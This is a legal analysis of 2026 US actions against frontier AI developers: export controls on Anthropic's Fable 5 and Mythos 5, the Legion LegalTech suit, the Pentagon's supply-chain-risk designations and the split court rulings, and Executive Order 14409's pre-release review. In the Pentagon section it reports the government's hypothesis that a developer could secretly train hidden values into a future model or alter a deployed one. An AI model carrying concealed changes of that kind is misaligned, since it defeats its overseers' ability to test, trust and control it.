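Commerce could have used a faster kind of listing in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to a holding category in the control list, where the department could have published the technical features that worried it. Other developers would then have known which of their models might also be controlled.

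A letter is useful when officials need to act within hours or don't want to publicise a weakness. But it doesn't tell anyone else what the standard is, and it makes favouritism harder to rule out. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds for his letter. One was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations (EAR), which deals with foreign military intelligence. The other was a clause on interim controls for emerging technology in ECRA, the statute that authorizes those regulations. Under either ground, the government had to show that the EAR covered the models and that Anthropic was exporting or transferring them.

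### Does a customer abroad receive an export?

Whether the order was lawful depends on what Commerce was trying to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights, the dangerous answers it might produce, and any access to the running model.

Weights are the part of a model that export law fits best, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But when a customer in Paris used Fable 5, the weights stayed on the servers that ran it, and the customer received only the model's answers. A control on the weights alone would therefore have restricted some of Anthropic's employees but not its customers.

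Those employees matter because of the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule. Giving an Indian engineer on a work visa access to the weight files would probably be a deemed export to India.

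It is much less clear that Anthropic "releases" a model to someone who types a question and reads the answer. In a 2016 rule, Commerce said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this to Fable 5, whose users never saw its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce had also concluded, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export if they received neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Commerce's consistency helps the challengers. Companies have relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in late June 2026.

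The government's best reply relies on distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can transfer the technology, selling unlimited answers amounts to releasing it.

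Harvard Law Review's essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly can't read. The EAR's deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. So the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model count as a release either.

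The analogy is good for foreigners inside the United States but weaker for customers abroad. The exclusion covers only deemed exports, so a company that sends object code to another country is still exporting software. For customers abroad, the challengers have to rely on the simpler argument that Anthropic sent those customers answers and kept the model. Distillation is a serious reason to restrict a customer who sends millions of suspicious queries, but it hardly explains banning a Canadian programmer who wants help with a contract template.

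Commerce could also argue that the answers themselves are exports. The EAR define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and working attack code might qualify. This argument would avoid the dispute about release, since Anthropic plainly sends each answer to the user. But Lutnick imposed controls on the models rather than on particular answers, and he identified no controlled item that the answers would help someone develop or use.

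To justify a ban on all access, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Courts usually defer to the executive on such questions, but the evidence might have weakened the government's case. Anthropic says that researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

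In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to items under the EAR. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce does not have this power yet. That inference is reasonable, but the bill is not very strong evidence for it. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about existing law, and a vote in one house in 2026 is little evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

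### A military-intelligence rule applied to every foreigner

Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users and uses in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets Commerce require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk of them reaching such a user. Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in every country, and he did not explain which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

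The government could answer that a narrower order would have been easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from France or borrow a Canadian's, and Anthropic admitted it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Lutnick's second letter referred to "diversion risks", which suggests the department had some version of this argument in mind. Mayer Brown thought public information about the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but the firm found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis.

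The theory works fairly well for anonymous customers but badly for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the company already knew who they were. Two weeks later Lutnick exempted those employees from the controls on Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, so a challenger could ask why he had needed to include them. The government might reply that it acted on a Friday evening with incomplete information and narrowed the order once it knew more.

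### Interim controls without interagency review

The ECRA clause is broader than section 744.22. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and it is not limited to military intelligence or particular countries. Its examples of such controls include informing a person that a licence is required. The clause is therefore a better basis for a worldwide order, but it raises a procedural problem.

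Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that ECRA requires before officials identify an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to sign off on "is informed" letters. He added that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 17 July 2026).

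Kessler's answer is plausible for an ordinary letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't really address the members' question. They asked how officials had identified the models as an emerging technology, and he described how officials handle licences. The government's better argument is that Congress allowed *interim* controls so that Commerce could act before a slow process finished. A challenger would reply that an interim control covers the period between identifying a technology and writing the final rule, and that nobody had identified this one.

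Commerce needed only one of its two grounds to hold up, but neither would help if using a model over the internet is not an export.

### Was Fable 5 "published"?

The government has the better argument on whether the EAR's exception for published software covers Fable 5. Anthropic let people use the model without giving them a copy, and it kept the weights secret. The case for the exception is that Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Harvard Law Review's essay calls the exception a plausible way out for the company. It would not have helped with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

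The argument is awkward for both sides. The challengers say customers receive no part of the model when they use it, which makes it hard to claim that Anthropic has published it. The government says access does release the model, but in that case Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to much of the world before Lutnick wrote his letter. A challenger can argue in the alternative that access releases nothing or that Anthropic had already published the model, and needs to win only one of these arguments.

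### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It called the order disproportionate and negotiated with the government. In a statement on 12 June, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but said this should happen through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and was building Fable 5 into its products. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it filed a complaint in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., asking a judge to cancel the order and saying it would seek a preliminary injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm to its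 business "existential", saying it could not regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. It also said in the complaint that Anthropic had been given about 90 minutes to comply, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

Legion claimed that the order exceeded ECRA and violated both IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The claims were not equally good:

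- ECRA: Legion argued that no export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. That alone would not have been enough, because Commerce can use an "is informed" letter for any item under the EAR, with or without a specific listing. But Legion could have combined it with the stronger argument that access is not an export.
- IEEPA: Legion argued that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the Berman Amendment protects. This was the kind of argument that beat the 2020 TikTok ban, but Lutnick had relied on ECRA, which has no such amendment.
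- The APA: ECRA's exemption from APA review would probably have defeated this claim unless Legion could show that Commerce had acted outside ECRA altogether.

By 31 July Legion had dropped the suit. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says the dismissal followed the return of international access to the models. Federal courts decide only live disputes, so the government would have had a good argument that the case was moot once Lutnick had withdrawn the order. No judge had to decide whether it was moot, because Legion ended the case itself.

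### How the arguments would have fared

The table gives each of the challengers' arguments two grades because ECRA's limits on judicial review would have made any challenge harder. The grades are estimates, since no court ruled on any of the arguments.

| The challengers' argument | If the judge simply looked for the best reading | If they had to show a plain excess of power |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign employees with access to the weights receive no export | Weak | Very weak |
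| Foreign customers inside the United States receive no release | Strong | Fairly strong, because Commerce's own rules define a release |
| Customers abroad receive no export | Fairly strong | Uncertain, because no rule mentions AI models served over the internet |
| Section 744.22 cannot support a worldwide order | Strong | Fairly strong for known, trusted users and uncertain for anonymous ones |
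| Commerce skipped the process for identifying emerging technology | Fairly strong | Uncertain, because the word "interim" gives the government something to argue |
| Anthropic had published Fable 5 | Weak | Very weak |

Rozenshtein viewed the government's position more favorably and called its legal framework "facially plausible". But he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to guess which provisions Lutnick had cited. He also doubted that remote use of a model is an export.

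Anthropic might also have had a due process claim like the one Ralls won, because Lutnick gave it no reasons in his letter. The government would have answered that the danger was too urgent for a hearing and that officials met Anthropic's technical staff three days later.

Commerce could fix much of this before it sends another letter. Several of the challengers' best arguments rest on the department's own regulations and advisory opinions, and ECRA lets it change those without public comment. If it redefined "release" to include remote use of a model, a challenger would have to argue that ECRA itself does not cover remote use. Kessler has told Congress that companies know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before releasing a model.

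## What did courts decide about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic?

Two federal courts reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026 a district judge in California struck down the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, along with two broader bans. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a second designation, which the department had issued the same day as the first but under a different statute. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear that case.

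The government was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, Anthropic's main model, so neither case concerned a safety rule. But unlike the June export-control order, these cases led to rulings, so they are the best evidence so far of how judges treat executive action against an American frontier developer when officials cite national security.

### "All lawful uses"

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025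 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department demanded a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides also stated their views publicly.

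Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the DPA to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no court decided whether he could. The government could have argued that it was ordering an existing product for national defence on different terms. Anthropic could have answered that the act lets officials put their orders first but not rewrite a supplier's conditions. The threat later hurt the government in court, because a DPA order would have treated Claude as essential to national security, yet Hegseth declared Anthropic a security risk three days after the meeting.

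Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump, in a social media post, ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also forbade any company doing business with the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. The formal designations were dated 3 March.

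### The two exclusion statutes

Both statutes let the government keep a risky supplier out of its technology systems. The legal site Lawfare identified only one earlier public use of either statute, in September 2025.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2011 law on attacks against defence systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Reach | The Defense Department's national security systems | Procurement across the federal government |
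| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Main findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two |
| Notice | The Secretary must explain the decision to Congress, but the statute gives the supplier no hearing first | The supplier can normally respond first, unless there is an urgent national security interest |

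The statutes also send challengers to different courts. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company must challenge a § 4713 exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice. Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation and the two social media orders in a federal district court in San Francisco. It filed that case and its D.C. Circuit case on 9 March.

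### What the government said about the risk

Judge Rita Lin blocked the § 3252 designation and both orders on 26 March while the California case continued. In August she granted summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, because the parties did not dispute the important facts.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department tests each new model before use. The government didn't rebut this evidence and stopped relying on Michael's warning.

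The government then argued that the danger lay in future versions of Claude. Nobody can fully inspect what a large AI model has learned, so a supplier could secretly train its own moral judgments into the next version, and testing might miss the change. Anthropic had already refused on principle to support some lawful military uses, and one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. Government lawyers said that the department could no longer trust Anthropic and that courts should defer to the department's predictions about such risks. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration. He thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps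 control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else. It is a much weaker justification for a ban covering agencies with no role in defence, or a boycott by contractors in their civilian business. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

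### Judge Lin's rulings

On the retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

Government lawyers argued that contract negotiation is not speech. Lin answered that the limits of military AI are a matter of public concern even when a company raises them in negotiations. The evidence of motive was unusually direct. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

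The government reasonably replied that Anthropic's speech had not caused its actions. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet officials acted only after it refused the contract term, and they kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements. Lin thought the timing suggested that the speech was the cause, because nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. She also noted that the government now feared secret tampering whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the supposed risk. That point is less conclusive, since the refusal to sign could itself have made officials distrust the company. Still, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same actions without the speech, and Lin held that it had not proved this.

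The due process claim concerned the lack of any hearing. Damage to reputation is not enough for such a claim, but Anthropic had also lost the right to compete for federal work. Lin then applied the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), under which a court weighs:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the procedure used will lead to a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk;
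- the government's interest, including the burden of extra safeguards.

Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. The risk of a mistake was high, because Michael had misunderstood how the company supplies its models and Anthropic could easily have corrected him. The government may act first and hear objections later in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money. But the department decided when to install any new version of Claude, so Lin saw no reason it could not have heard from Anthropic first. Secrecy did not prevent this either, since the government filed its entire record publicly.

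Anthropic also won under the APA. The government admitted that no statute authorized the contractor boycott and argued that Hegseth could not have meant his post literally. Lin replied that Hegseth had made the order effective immediately and had never withdrawn it. She also held that the designation exceeded § 3252, because the statute covers covert acts by adversaries and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

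The department also broke the required procedure. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure would work, but there was no discussion of alternatives in the record or in his letters to Congress. A regulation assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it. The government called these errors harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision, but Lin thought better information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

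Lin also found the decision arbitrary. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome, and the government's reasons shifted during the lawsuit. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin concluded that the security rationale appeared to be a pretext.

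A separate APA provision forbids agencies from imposing sanctions without legal authority. Lin applied it against nine agencies, including the Defense Department, that had ordered an end to their use of Claude. She ruled for five other agencies because the record did not show that their decisions were final.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump violated the separation of powers by ordering every agency to drop its products without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The claim resembled the one that defeated Truman in the steel case, but a President has a stronger legal basis for telling his agencies what to buy than for seizing private steel mills. Anthropic mentioned procurement statutes only in passing, and under *Dalton v. Specter* an argument that the President exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly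 exceeded his own constitutional powers.

The loss made little difference to Anthropic, because Lin relied on other grounds to bar the agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Her judgment still allowed them to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

In the § 4713 case, three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while they considered it. They accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm but called it a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were more worried about judges managing the military's AI supply during "an active military conflict". Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* says that the panel expressly avoided the merits, so this order did not contradict Lin's March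 injunction.

At the argument on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reports that the department reaffirmed the designation on 3 June. Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision, and the court combined the two cases.

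On 25 September Katsas and Rao ruled for the government. The main dispute was over the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute. Anthropic argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress meant hostile acts. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and he considered that manipulation even if the company had "noble intentions".

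The majority also found "ample support" for the department's fears. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim about post-deployment tampering in this case too. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. They also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. Lin had given little weight to one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

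The constitutional claims also failed. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the department had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it contest the decision. The majority also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She also thought contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled national security threats. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own account of the threats.

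Katsas's reading fits the word "manipulate", but it has no obvious limit, because every software company decides what its product will and will not do. Suppliers' main protection is then the requirement that the government find the blacklisting necessary and find that no milder alternative exists. That requirement protects them little if judges accept such findings as readily as this panel did.

Anthropic petitioned for rehearing on 13 October (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*), and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed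 rulings for the executive. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast. Unless the court steps in, the § 4713 designation stays in force while Lin's judgment blocks the other designation.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Differences in the statutes' wording explain much of the split. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because § 3252 requires an adversary and § 4713 does not.

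The courts also reviewed measures of different breadth. Lin considered a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached far beyond defence, while the D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the department's own systems and contracts. The broader measures are easier to see as punishment.

Neither difference fully explains the constitutional rulings. The same officials issued both designations on the same day, over the same refusal, but the two courts reached different conclusions about the officials' reasons.

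The majority's due process ruling is hard to reconcile with *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided five weeks earlier. In that case, the court held that the department should have heard from a company before listing it as a "Chinese military company", and refused to presume that a response would have made no difference. In Anthropic's case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority treated the missing steps as harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The government can answer that Hegseth had made a finding of urgency under § 4713, but that finding is open to doubt because the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

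### Which defects would a new law cure?

The table sorts the defects Lin found by whether Congress could have removed them with a statute written for AI.

| Defect | Cause | Would a new statute cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| No law authorized the contractor boycott | Executive action beyond any delegated power | Yes, if Congress authorized one, though it could still violate a constitutional right |
| Anthropic was not an "adversary" | Use of an old law written for saboteurs | Yes: Congress could choose a broader definition |
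| The wrong official assessed the risk, and nobody discussed milder measures | Haste | No: officials would have to follow the new law's steps too |
| Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Haste | No: due process applies under any statute |
| The reasons came after the decision and then shifted | Haste and motive | No, unless Congress also exempted the decision from APA review |
| Officials punished the company for its speech | Motive | No: the First Amendment applies under any statute |

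Only the first two defects arose because the government chose to use an executive power. An agency enforcing a new AI law would still have to hear from the developer and settle its reasons before announcing a penalty. The D.C. Circuit's ruling suggests that a hasty decision can survive in court if the statute is broadly worded, at least when the judges accept that officials had a real security concern. But § 4713 covers only what the government and its contractors buy, so even after winning, the government could not use it to stop Anthropic from selling Claude to everyone else.

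## Who can challenge an executive AI regime, and what can a court do?

A company can challenge an executive regime only if officials have harmed it or are about to, and the companies with the best cases often prefer to negotiate. A legally weak regime can therefore last a long time without any judge ruling on it. For example, the system for reviewing frontier models that the White House set up in the summer of 2026 relies on requests, and the government has kept its terms secret. The main lawsuit over it seeks only documents.

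### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He cited no particular statute as authority. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a draft he abandoned in May set the review period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

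Under the final version, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive it;
- work with officials to select those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

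The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer.

Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This helps the government in court, because a challenger can hardly claim that the order requires a licence. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the export controls that Commerce imposed on Anthropic ten days after the order a "stark contradiction" of it. That may be a fair political criticism, but Commerce was using a separate legal power that the order left unchanged.

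The government was influencing releases before it had finished designing the framework. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and said the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

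On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete but would not describe it. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) reports that the official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

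Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked four agencies for the records on 7 August and sued them under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Anyone who requests federal records and does not get them can sue under that act, so the group did not have to show that the framework had harmed it. It argued that secrecy prevents ordinary accountability because "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify."

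Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found. They include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". For the framework's legal basis, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. It withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

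### Voluntary cooperation or licensing?

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a "de facto licensing" system in which officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to set the rules and guarantee access to the courts.

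Critics on the right have reached a similar conclusion. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, compares the informal AI process unfavourably with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Londoño dislikes that kind of approval too, but Congress set it up, and a company can at least see the reasons for a decision and contest them. He thinks the AI process is "essentially undisputable".

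*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the order as "light-touch". Mondaq's *New AI Executive Order Calls For Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* presents it as continuing the Biden administration's approach, since leading developers promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems before release. Cooperation can also help a developer, because government testers may know things about foreign hackers that the company doesn't, and partners with early access can fix weak software before criminals get the same model.

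The critics have good evidence about how the system worked in practice. OpenAI changed its launch two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models offline. The withheld records include 28 messages to AI labs, dated 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared for early access, so officials were apparently approving lists of customers.

But no public evidence shows what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. No known rule made it illegal to release GPT-5.6 without permission, as a licensing law would. OpenAI may have agreed because it feared an export-control letter, wanted good relations with the government, or thought a short delay was sensible. Its reasons matter because a court is unlikely to strike down an arrangement that a company freely accepted.

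### Getting into court

A challenger has to satisfy several requirements before a judge will consider whether an executive action is lawful:

- Standing: the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, or soon will. The defendant must have caused the injury, and a court order must be able to relieve it.
- Ripeness: the dispute does not depend on future events that may never happen.
- Final agency action: for a suit under the APA, the agency has finished deciding, and its decision has legal consequences. Anthropic lost its APA claims against five agencies in the blacklisting case because it could not show this.
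- Mootness: the dispute must still be live when the court rules.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. California* (2026) shows how the first two can protect an executive order. In an order on elections, Trump told one department to compile lists of citizens, the Attorney General to prioritize certain prosecutions and the Postal Service to propose a rule on ballots. A group of states challenged the order, and a district judge blocked it as unconstitutional. On 24 August the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the government carry it out during the appeal. The majority held that the order "neither requires nor forbids anything of anyone outside the Executive Branch", so it did not injure the states.

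The states had already spent money preparing for the changes, but the majority said that plaintiffs cannot create standing by spending money to guard against a harm that may never come. It added that the states could challenge the Postal Service's final rule if it harmed them. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the government could now carry out an order that no judge had found constitutional.

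Executive Order 14409 has much the same structure. Trump addressed it to his own officials and told them to follow existing law. A developer that hired staff to prepare for the 30-day review would probably lack standing to challenge the order until an agency required the developer to do something.

A binding rule is much easier to challenge. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug makers contest a labelling rule before the government had enforced it, because their only other choices were to pay for new labels or risk prosecution. An AI developer facing a public licensing rule would be in a similar position.

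Officials can also try to end a lawsuit by withdrawing the order, but this does not always work. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American citizen off its No Fly List and said that, based on the information it then had, it would not put him back. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same again.

Courts can also hear a dispute that ends too quickly to litigate if the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. An 18-day export-control order is short enough, but a customer would have to show that officials were likely to cut off its access to another model.

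### Who would sue?

| Plaintiff | Could it sue? | Would it want to? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if an order binds it or officials coerce it | Often not: it may need the same officials' cooperation for its next model |
| Customer | Probably, if a government order cuts off a service it uses; a mere request to the developer makes causation harder to prove | Sometimes: it depends less on the government, but its reason for suing may disappear once access returns |
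| Foreign employee | Probably, if the employee works in the United States and an order keeps them from doing their job | Rarely: a suit could strain relations with the employer, and a visa holder may fear the government |
| State | Only for its own injury, such as a state agency losing a model it uses; it generally cannot sue the federal government just to protect residents | Often, if its leaders oppose the President |
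| Rival developer | Yes, if the government's action gives a competitor an advantage | It depends: a rival gains customers when a competitor's model goes offline, but loses them if officials clear the competitor first |

Anthropic's choices in 2026 show why the strongest plaintiff may choose not to sue. It sued over the blacklisting after talks had failed, but it negotiated over the export controls, and both models were available again within weeks. Even a successful lawsuit might have taken longer.

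Customers have less to lose by suing, but a voluntary arrangement makes their case harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court rejected their case because they could not link the removals to the officials, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts. A business that had to wait for GPT-5.6 would have better evidence, since OpenAI said publicly that it limited the launch at the government's request. But the model would probably be on general sale by the time a judge considered the case.

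After Legion LegalTech dropped its suit over the June export controls, its founder backed Protect Democracy's records suit in the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026).

A rival's best precedent is *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970). A federal regulator had allowed banks to sell data-processing services, and the Supreme Court let companies that already sold those services sue over the new competition. An AI company could make a similar claim if officials favoured a competitor's model. It would first need to know what the officials had decided, which is hard while the framework and the lists of partners remain secret.

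### When does a request become coercion?

Officials may criticize a company and ask it to change its plans, but they may not use threats to make it suppress speech the government dislikes.

The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers. According to the NRA's complaint, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting in 2018 and told them that her department would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. The Supreme Court held unanimously that if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. She could not use her power over insurers to punish the NRA's advocacy, even though its insurance programmes had broken New York law.

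When judging an official's message to a company, courts commonly consider its wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. None of these four factors decides the case alone.

OpenAI could make a decent argument on the second question, because the Commerce Department had just used its export powers against a direct competitor. Kessler's remark to Congress about the department's "tools at our disposal" helps OpenAI on the third and fourth questions, although he made it after the GPT-5.6 launch. The wording of the original request is unknown.

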